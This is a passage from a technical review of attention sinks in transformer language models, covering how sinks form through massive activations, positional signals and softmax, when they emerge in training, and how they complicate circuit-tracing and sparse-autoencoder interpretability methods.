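1. In the first layer, the first token can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value. At later positions, each head averages several values that point in different directions, which usually makes its output shorter.
2. The feed-forward layers of the first two layers respond to this difference. They add a very long vector at the first position, and it points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.
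3. This vector dominates the residual stream at that position. Every later layer rescales its input to a standard length, so almost nothing of the original token remains in what it receives.
4. The keys at the first position are therefore nearly the same for every text, and heads in later layers can learn queries that match them.

Peng and colleagues use a simple model to show why averaging shortens the output. Suppose every value has length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with some common direction, and the values are otherwise unrelated. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

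$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o_i\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_{j} A_{ij}^2$$

At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the output has length about 0.66 when a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, and about 0.51 when it spreads its attention evenly over 64.

The measured lengths follow this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first layer's attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the first two positions differed by only 1% (1.04 and 1.03). That difference seems too small to distinguish the first position, so the direction of the output probably matters as well as its length.

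An experiment by Siquan Li and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues cite, supports the idea that isolation makes a token a sink. Blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but lengthening the token's vector did not.

The mark lasts because normalization makes long vectors hard to turn. If $r(x)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x$, and $\delta_\perp$ is the part of a small added vector $\delta$ that is perpendicular to $x$, then

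$$\mathrm{Norm}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{Norm}(x) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}$$

If $x$ is a hundred times longer, adding the same vector to it changes its direction a hundred times less. Peng and colleagues use this to explain why the direction of $x$ stays stable as training changes the weights, but the same effect applies to whatever later layers add to $x$.

Mistral-7B is an exception. Without BOS, its sink rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. The cause may be that BOS always came first in Mistral's training texts. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained in that way also lost their sink when BOS was missing. Peng and colleagues instead attribute the drop to sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so later tokens can no longer attend to BOS. But Gu and colleagues trained small models with such windows and still found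 a sink on the first token of texts without BOS, provided the window was large enough.

### The query bias in GPT-2

GPT-2 marks the first position more directly, because it adds a learned vector for each position to its input. Its heads also have a query bias, a trained vector $b^Q$ that the head adds to every query. Llama's heads have no such bias. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, showed how the two features combine in the 124-million-parameter version. Before scaling, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

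$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W^Q)\cdot k_j + b^Q \cdot k_j$$

The second term doesn't depend on $i$. If the key at some position points in the same direction as the query bias, that position gets a higher score from every token in the text.

In GPT-2, the first position has such a key. The first feed-forward layer turns the position vector for position 1 into a vector with three very large entries, in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In most later layers, the key matrix and the query bias make these three coordinates contribute most to the second term. The processed vectors for all other positions produce keys that point away from the query bias.

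Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 40-token texts from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They changed one part of the model at a time and measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of the text, averaged over heads in layers 4 to 11. If attention were spread evenly, the first position would receive about 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
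|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's content removed, position vector kept | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Processed vectors of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three large coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

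Replacing one position vector eliminated the sink, while removing the token's content changed almost nothing, so the sink depends on the position vector rather than the token. The comparison between the three large coordinates and three random ones is also convincing, because both changes remove the same number of weights.

The evidence for the other parts is more mixed. Skipping every feed-forward layer is so disruptive that it reveals little about the first one. Swapping the processed vectors is a more specific test, but it measured only attention to position 1, not how much position 2 gained. As a control, the researchers swapped the original position vectors' directions in the feed-forward output. This left attention to position 1 at 0.557, but the output may have contained little of those directions to swap.

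The query bias also explains only part of the sink. Without it, the first position still received 0.251 of the attention, about seven times an even share. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute and leave them for future work.

### Massive activations

In both Llama and GPT-2, the residual stream vector at the first position has a few entries far larger than any others. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described these "massive activations" systematically in 2024. They often occur at the same tokens as sinks, but massive activations are in the residual stream and sinks are in the attention weights, so researchers can measure them separately.

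*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. The activations first appear in the feed-forward network of the second layer and stay nearly the same size through most of the model. The feed-forward network of the 31st layer then cancels them by adding values of about the same size but opposite sign.

A single feed-forward layer can produce such large numbers because, in Llama, it multiplies two projections of its input together. For the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

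$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the layer's normalized input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large number. An input with ten times the component along $s$ produces an output a hundred times as large. Since all affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token gets a large component along $s$ because it attends only to itself. Attention then amounts to multiplying the token's vector by one fixed matrix, which moves almost any token towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues placed each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens in the first position, 31,887 developed massive activations. The proportion was above 98% in all seven models they tested. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose input vectors had probably changed little during training.

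The same process explains why full stops and newlines often become sinks. In the early layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many heads. They are then almost as isolated as the first token, so they too develop massive activations. This fits the experiment in which blocking a token's access to earlier tokens made it a sink.

Normalization then removes most of the differences between such tokens. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Its root mean square is about 22.1, so normalization reduces the large entries to about 45 and the others to about 0.045. If all the entries were 1, normalization would leave them unchanged. The key therefore depends almost entirely on the large entries, and it is nearly the same for every such token because the proportions of those entries are nearly fixed.

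Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B was much shorter than other keys. It still received high scores because it pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Heads also need enough dimensions to keep this key apart from all others. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with heads of different sizes, the sink rate was 4.1% with 8-dimensional queries and keys and 46.0% with 128-dimensional ones. Larger total capacity could explain part of that increase, but the pattern was similar when they held the total fixed by using more heads of a smaller size.

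### Sinks without massive activations

If massive activations produce the constant key, they would seem to cause sinks, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they do. The researchers report that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, which was layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and between layers 2 and 7 in the ten models they list. In that layer, normalization magnifies the first token's vector more than other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward network then amplifies it much further. When the researchers removed this network from Qwen3-4B, large values still arose but faded in later layers. When they removed the normalization before it, the massive activations remained but were much smaller.

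Shi and colleagues also found that the trained model depends on these coordinates. When they masked the largest entries of the first token's vector as it entered attention, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PIQA, a benchmark of two-choice questions, fell from 80.30% to 49.24%. When they instead masked the entries with the largest normalization weights, the sink weakened and accuracy rose slightly, to 81.03%.

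However, the sink sometimes appears before the massive activation. The attention map for layer 7 of Qwen3-4B already shows a sink, although attention comes before the feed-forward layer that creates the massive activation. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token's vector already had a fixed direction, so the sink could begin without the massive activation.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found a clearer mismatch in Qwen3 between the layer where a sink forms and the layer where activation size jumps. The model had formed a sink by layer 3 on 10 of 50 prompts and formed one at layer 7 on the other 40, but activation size jumped at layer 6 in both groups.

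The single layer's location is also uncertain in some models. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but Peng and colleagues found that the same model's first position had a long vector with a fixed direction after only two layers.

Sun and colleagues tested the causal claim by training new models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the normalization:

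| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each attention and feed-forward layer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Before and after each | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| As above, but normalizing only queries and keys on the way into attention | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Replaced by a function that limits each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |

Normalizing a layer's output limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream, so extreme values can't build up. DynamicTanh, the function in the last row, treats each entry separately, so one large entry no longer shrinks the others. In every case the massive activations were much smaller, but the sinks remained and the models predicted text about as well as before.

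A model can also have very large activations with few attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues counted the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the sink rate fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation grew to 38,470. When they counted it only from position 2,048, the sink rate was 1.2% and the largest activation was still 7,193.

Peng and colleagues used a different method to separate sinks from the first position's long vector. They reserved 16 coordinates of the residual stream for the first position and set those coordinates to zero at every other position. In models trained this way, sinks were more common than in ordinary models, but the first position's vector was much shorter.

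These results are consistent with the masking experiment in Qwen3-4B. That model had learned to build its sink from massive activations, so masking them was very harmful. The models in the table had to learn another way to build one from the start. Massive activations are therefore part of how many existing models build a sink, but a sink doesn't require them.

### Compression and the spectrum

Massive activations also change how compressed a model's representations appear. If we stack the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix, its singular values measure how strongly the rows extend along different directions. Suppose one vector has length 100 and 63 others have length 1. Then at least 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,063, or more than 99%, lies along a single direction.

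Queipo-de Llano and colleagues use this connection in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* to argue that massive activations explain both sinks and "compression valleys", stretches of layers in which the representations seem to occupy very few directions. On their account, a model first mixes information between tokens, then compresses it and finally refines it for prediction.

The example shows why a massive activation would produce a valley, but also that a single token can cause the whole effect, even if the other 63 vectors are as varied as before. Models with extra normalization are a good test of how closely valleys and sinks are connected. If massive activations cause the valleys, these models should have sinks but much shallower valleys.

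In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) also used singular values, but those of the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into word predictions. According to Shi and colleagues, Cancedda found that the model writes BOS's vector into a "dark subspace" and that this vector is stable across layers. Directions in this subspace have little influence on which word the model predicts, so a model could keep a large, constant vector there without distorting its predictions. A researcher who translated that vector into words would learn little about what it does.

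Yang and Song asked whether the singular values change before a sink forms during a single pass through the model. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads gave the first position an average weight above 0.3. Since sinks tend to form at about the same depth in a given model, a classifier could predict them well from the layer number alone. They therefore compared prompts only at the same layer of the same model, before a sink had formed.

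A classifier using the current attention weights predicted whether a sink would form in the next layer with an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is perfect. Adding summaries of the singular values raised this to 0.913. In a stricter comparison, the summaries helped most when the sink was two or three layers away and didn't help when the window extended to four. A single extreme activation didn't account for the improvement. The effect may not be reliable, because the confidence interval for the gain two layers ahead included zero in a test on 372 new Qwen3 prompts.

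Yang and Song also directly altered the 32 largest singular values of a layer's output after the layer had computed its attention, and compared the result with random changes of the same size. Relative to the random changes, later attention to the sink fell by about 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, but rose by 0.056 in GPT-OSS. The singular values can therefore influence a sink, but the effects are small and differ in sign between models, so they don't seem to be a step common to all sinks.

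### When sinks appear during training

Sinks are learned, and they can appear early in training. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, the sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Lower learning rates delayed it. No sink formed when the models trained for the same number of steps on drastically less distinct text. Sinks also formed in a model without position encoding, at a rate of 20.35%, compared with 18.18% for the standard model. In that model, causal masking alone must have been enough to distinguish the first position.

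The most informative of these experiments replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without dividing by the total, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights afterwards to make the sink rates comparable. The rate fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the model's loss was slightly lower (3.70 instead of 3.73). When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total during training, the sink returned, at a rate of 30.24%.

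In models with a billion parameters, unnormalized sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The models with sigmoid attention also had no massive activations.

This is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' view that sinks result from massive activations rather than from softmax. Both are causes, since softmax makes a default position useful and massive activations are one way to create it. But only softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to a fixed total seems to explain why training produces a sink.

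A fixed start token (BOS) can speed up sink formation. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters, and after 20 billion tokens the sink rate was 36.33% with BOS and 10.34% without it. After 100 billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared (76.58% with BOS and 79.89% without). They suggest that without BOS, the model has to predict a different second word for every first word, and that learning to do so interferes with forming a constant vector at the first position. If that were the main obstacle, leaving out the prediction at the first position should also help models that have BOS. When they tried this at three learning rates, the sink rate rose at one and fell at the other two.

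Heads with other functions can form much earlier than sinks. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared training checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE uses only some of its feed-forward components for each token. Xu looked for sinks and for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In OLMo, induction heads had formed by 23 billion training tokens, but the share of heads that were sinks did not reach half until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion.

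The size of this gap depends on how many heads must qualify. Xu counted induction as present once three heads passed the threshold, but counted the sink as present only once half of all heads had become sinks. With a 10% cutoff for sinks, the sink appears at 41 billion tokens in OLMoE, only about twice as late as induction, and at the same checkpoint as induction in Pythia. The results still show that a model can have working induction heads while sinks are rare.

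The three models also acquired sinks at different speeds. In OLMo, the share of sink heads jumped from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at the next checkpoint. In Pythia and OLMoE, it rose gradually to final values of 57.8% and 75.8%. OLMo and OLMoE had similar training data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

In all three models, sinks became common in the middle layers before spreading to layers closer to the input. The first two layers had none at any checkpoint. Xu attributes this to the transformer architecture, but the Llama results suggest a simpler explanation. Nearly every head in Llama 3.1 8B's second layer had a sink with BOS, and almost none did without it. Pythia has no fixed start token, so its lowest layers have nothing constant to attend to until the feed-forward layers have marked the first position. The two studies used different measures, but the effect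 of BOS in Llama is too large for that to matter much.

A high sink rate is not a reliable sign that training is going well. Sun and colleagues call it a robust proxy for healthy optimization, but when they kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it, the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 56.8% while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the ordinary model with the lowest sink rate, 33.24%, had the highest average benchmark score. Doubling the number of training tokens did raise the sink rate in Sun and colleagues' main model, from 46.0% to 63.3%, but the model's largest activation fell by about half.

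### Repeated tokens and the case for several mechanisms

Gu and colleagues found that repeating one token throughout a text removed the sink in the Llama and Mistral models they tested, but not in GPT-2. The circuits in Llama and GPT-2 explain the difference. In Llama, all the copies have the same value vector, so averaging them gives every copy the same attention output as the first. The feed-forward layers then give every copy massive activations, as if each were the first token, and the attention spreads across them. GPT-2's circuit starts from the position vector, which differs between copies, so the first copy still becomes the sink.

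Even a few repetitions at the start of a text can worsen a model's predictions. Peng and colleagues repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the loss on the rest of the text:

| Model | BOS once | BOS eight times | First word once, no BOS | First word eight times, no BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.22 | 3.92 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
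| Mistral-7B | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.44 |

One possible reason is that several sinks together are harder to override. In the earlier example, an ordinary token with a score of 10 left only 1.8% of the attention for a sink with a score of 6. Eight such sinks would together receive about 12.8%, so the head would copy less from the token it had matched. The repeated text is also unusual, which could raise the loss on its own, but repeating the first word hardly affected Mistral without BOS, which has almost no sink to duplicate.

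The difference between Llama and GPT-2 is good evidence that more than one mechanism can produce a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues reach the same conclusion, noting that models without any one component of the GPT-2 circuit can still have sinks. Llama has no query bias, and one of Gu and colleagues' models had no position encoding. When Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward layer with attention, the sink rate was 73.9%, higher than in the standard model.

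Despite their different components, the circuits in Llama and GPT-2 work similarly. In both, a feed-forward layer near the input turns some indication of the first position into a few very large entries, and later key matrices turn those entries into a key that most queries match. Models can also form sinks without this mechanism. Those trained with DynamicTanh had no very large entries, yet they had the highest sink rate in the normalization experiments. Nobody has yet traced how they mark the first position.

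## Sinks in circuit analysis and in the study of reasoning

Researchers tracing a computation through a model must decide how to treat an attention sink, a position that attracts much of the attention but may contain almost no information about the text. They often ignore it, either by assuming that heads attending to it are idle or by leaving it out of their data. This simplifies the analysis but can omit part of the explanation.

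### The first token as a resting place

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treated the first token this way when they analyzed small transformers with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They looked for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. They studied where each attention head attends separately from what it copies.

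In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If there is no earlier occurrence, such a head attends to the special token at the start and, they say, does nothing. They describe this token as a default or resting position with a small value vector. In their diagrams, they therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had done.

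Idle positions nearly vanish from such a diagram, which is useful when a researcher is studying what a head copied. A sink with a large value vector would stay visible, so the diagram also helps check whether the head is idle. But it doesn't show how the sink affects the other weights. If a token gets only a tenth of the attention because the rest goes to the sink, the diagram shows a small contribution but not the reason it is small.

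### Leaving sinks out of feature dictionaries

A vector in the residual stream usually represents many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite such vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from its training data. Massive activations are a likely reason for excluding BOS. Suppose BOS has a vector of length 100 and 63 other tokens have vectors of length 1. Training minimizes the squared error, so an error of 10% of the BOS vector's length would add 100 to the total, while reconstructing the other 63 vectors as zero would add only 63. Training would therefore favor reconstructing BOS accurately, even if the other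 vectors were reconstructed poorly.

Scaling would cause a similar problem. *Gemma Scope* divides all the training vectors by one fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1. Including BOS in the example would shrink the ordinary vectors to a length of about 0.08. The imbalance may be milder in Gemma 2, which normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and feed-forward layer. That design greatly reduced massive activations in the models that Sun and colleagues trained.

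Excluding BOS from an autoencoder's training data does little harm if the aim is to find features of the text, because the BOS vector is the same for every text and doesn't need a dictionary. But the exclusion can make it harder to explain why a head attended to BOS. An autoencoder that never trained on BOS vectors may have no suitable features for them, and most of the BOS vector could end up in the reconstruction error.

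*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) excludes the first position of every sequence, whatever token is there. It joins documents end to end, cuts the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens and samples one of the remaining positions from each. The first token of such a sequence is usually an arbitrary word from the middle of a document, but in many models it still becomes a sink. A rule that excluded only BOS tokens would miss it.

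Neither rule removes sinks that form later in a text. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found had residual-stream vectors at least ten times as long as the average token's, so a few of them could still distort an autoencoder's training. Filtering out unusually long vectors would remove these sinks, as would filtering by their criterion, a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS vector. Either filter would also discard any information about the text at those positions.

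### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use attribution graphs to trace how one feature leads to another. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts the outputs of the feed-forward layers from a small number of active features. Each graph describes a single prompt, and its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors. Each edge measures how much one node directly adds to another.

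The transcoder only approximates the feed-forward layers. When the Anthropic researchers substituted it for those layers in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back so that the outputs match the original model's exactly.

Attention would normally make the edges hard to define, because changing a feature can change where heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by freezing the attention patterns. They record the weights from the original run and treat them as constants, a technique that Elhage and colleagues had described. A head then simply moves a fixed fraction of each value. A later version of the method gives head $h$'s contribution to the edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ as

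$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(u_s W^V_h W^O_h \cdot u_t\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' strengths, $u_s$ and $u_t$ are their directions, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the frozen attention weight.

Applying the formula to sinks is an inference, but it implies that a no-op sink will almost disappear from an attribution graph. The sink's value is close to zero, so no strong edge starts there, but the sink still affects every other edge through $A^h_{ij}$. In the earlier five-token example, the matching token gets 0.982 of the attention. If the sink's score rose from 6 to 10, the matching token would get 0.500 and its edges would be about half as strong, even though nothing at that token had changed.

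Freezing attention can leave the most important part of a computation out of an attribution graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these.

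Ameisen and colleagues suspect a less obvious omission in their graph of how the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" has very little influence on the answer, "DAG", in this graph. They think it may mainly influence where the heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Why explaining a score does not explain the pattern

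Several other methods also take attention patterns as given. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers, and transcoders that move features between positions using the model's own attention patterns. The researchers found many interpretable features, but they say these methods can't explain how the patterns form, even in principle.

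Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with query-key attribution. An attention score depends on the residual-stream vectors at two positions. If a sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, this is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f\, a_g\, \big(u_f W^Q\big)\cdot\big(u_g W^K\big) + \text{terms involving biases or errors}$$

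where $f$ runs over the features at the attending position $i$ and $g$ over those at the attended position $j$. Researchers can then list the pairs that raised or lowered the score the most.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a general search for names with a more specific search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads between the two positions, apparently because later heads compensated when the original ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many interventions.

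A complete account of a score still doesn't explain the attention pattern, because softmax compares scores. If the sink is at position 1, then

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{i1}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{i1}}$$

A feature pair that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on the weights. One that adds to a single token's score may have a large or a small effect, depending on the competition. The table gives the attention weight of one token that competes with three ordinary tokens with a score of 0, with and without a sink whose score is 6:

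| Token's score | Weight without the sink | Weight with the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.118 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.982 |

Without a sink, a pair that raises the token's score from 0 to 4 would almost determine the attention pattern. With the sink, the token gets only 12% of the attention, but raising its score from 6 to 10 makes it dominant. Query-key attribution would assign the pair the same contribution of 4 in both cases.

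Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that, although their method can decompose the scores at every position, including negative contributions, researchers still have to search by hand for the contributions that kept attention away from a token. They don't discuss sinks specifically, but a fairly direct inference is that a sink constantly competes with other tokens for attention, so researchers should decompose its score alongside that of the token of interest.

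In GPT-2, the result would probably be easy to interpret. The sink gets much of its score from the product of the query bias and the first position's key, so the largest terms should pair the bias with whatever represents that position. Kamath and colleagues found bias terms with a similar role in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some heads had a constant tendency to attend to correct answers. But if the autoencoder has no features for the first position, the sink's score would consist mostly of error terms. Excluding BOS from training could therefore make it impossible to interpret the sink, which is the main competitor for attention.

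Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include the competition in their calculation. Their method, ACC++, divides what earlier components wrote to the residual stream into simple signals. Each signal $k$ contributes an amount $C_{km}$ to the score of each token $m$. The method gradually increases all the scores from zero to their actual values and credits the signal with

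$$\text{IG}_k = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(C_{kj} - \sum_m C_{km}\,p_m(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where $p_m(t)$ is token $m$'s attention weight at stage $t$ and $j$ is the token whose attention needs explaining. A signal gets credit only for raising token $j$'s score by more than the weighted average over all tokens.

Suppose one signal gives the matching token its score of 10 and another gives the sink its score of 6. Their credits are about 1.27 and −0.49, and the negative credit makes the sink's effect on the pattern explicit. The credits sum to 0.78, which is the token's actual weight of 0.982 minus the even share of 0.2 it would get if all scores were zero.

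ACC++ then removes the signals with the most credit until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In this example, removing the matching signal lowers the weight to 0.002, so the search stops before it reaches the signal that maintains the sink. The resulting circuit would identify what drew attention to the token, but not how strong the match had to be to overcome the sink.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end with "Mary". In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 87 components, compared with 688 for an earlier method that replaced softmax with a linear approximation. ACC++ also defines its signals more narrowly, so its treatment of competition may account for only part of the reduction.

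The same method found that one head in GPT-2 can produce the same attention for different reasons. If the correct name comes second in the opening pair, earlier heads mark it as the second item, and the head attends to it because of that mark. If the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about the sentence's structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the measured signals differed between the two kinds of sentence.

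Whole attention patterns remain difficult to explain. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn query and key features that together reproduce a head's pattern after softmax, including any sink. They couldn't reproduce the patterns closely with a small number of simple features. In almost all their variations, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. This may be because the heads attend mainly to a sink at most other positions, which would take few additional features to reproduce.

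### What token patterns reveal about a head

A simpler way to study a head is to look at many texts and note which tokens attend to which. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for this and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method works well for some heads. One early head had three separate behaviours. It connected the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", connected the pieces of long words, and attended from each newline to an earlier one.

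The third behaviour shows why a researcher shouldn't identify sinks by token type. Newlines are common sinks in Llama 2, but in this head, attention to the previous newline is part of a computation that measures the width of a line of text. The patterns also showed only part of the head's rule for handling years. When Luger and colleagues substituted each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not noticed in the examples.

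Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. Query-key attribution revealed a feature for Zambia at the position of "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had copied the information to "a". On an attention map, the later head could easily be mistaken for a resting head, since "a" means almost nothing.

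Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other countries. Attention to "a" fell to 0.08 for Zambia, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. These results fit their earlier finding that the head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. A true sink should keep most of its attention when the attending word changes and no better match is available, so changing that word is a useful test of whether an apparently meaningless token is a sink.

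A more systematic test of this tendency used 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Because this comparison is only between cities, it would hold even if the first token received most of the attention. It therefore shows the head's preference among the cities, but not how much the head contributed.

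HeadVis examines one pair of positions at a time, and Luger and colleagues say that logic that depends on competition between keys "would be invisible to us". They ask how often heads follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B", which a head can implement just by giving A a higher score than B. The apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B follows this rule, with an apostrophe as A and BOS as B. Explaining why an apostrophe gets a high score would not explain why the head otherwise attends to BOS.

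### Sink heads in automatically discovered circuits

Researchers can also let an algorithm find the circuit for a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for five Pythia models on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The algorithm tested each connection by replacing what it carried with the corresponding output from a prompt without the repetition, and removed the connection if the model's prediction hardly changed.

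Many heads in the resulting circuits attended mainly to the first token. To find out whether they mattered, the researchers removed all the connections they classified as belonging to BOS sinks, and compared the result with removing the same number of connections at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Full circuit | Without sink connections | Without random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
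| Pythia-160M | 89.9 | 22.4 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 96.0 | 76.7 | 3.4 |

Sink connections were less important than random ones, but the smaller model clearly depended on them. Makou and colleagues suggest that these connections suppress competing attention rather than carry the target word. The large loss in Pythia-160M also suggests that some of these heads did more than attend to the first token. A head that only did that in both prompts would produce nearly the same output each time, so exchanging its outputs, as the circuit-finding procedure does, should make little difference. The heads that mattered probably did something at the repeated words that is hard to see because they usually attend to the first token.

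Makou and colleagues searched for circuits separately with rare words, common words and mixtures, and the algorithm found different circuits that worked almost equally well on all of these inputs. Sink heads were much less likely than other heads to appear in all of the circuits. Whether a sink head is included in a task's circuit may therefore depend on which examples the algorithm used.

This fits an argument in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) that BOS can be important to the whole model even if many sink heads are expendable. Sinks also don't seem necessary for a readable copying circuit. After *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use sparser attention, BOS received almost no attention from layer 5 onward, and a copying task required fewer heads.

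### Idle heads and the steps of an argument

A researcher studying reasoning wants to know which pieces of information a model combined and in what order. Sinks are useful for this mainly because they can mark when a head had nothing to add. In an induction head, for example, a high weight on the first token means the head found no earlier occurrence to copy from. If the sink's value vector is known to be short, the remaining weight, $1 - A_{i1}$, indicates how active the head was at each step.

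An attention head's inactivity can be part of a model's reasoning. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads", which do so when the two conflict. They then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

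The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. They detected whether the numbers were consistent with each other, and Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first calculated the answer and then compared it with 23. Here the attention pattern is close to being the result of the check.

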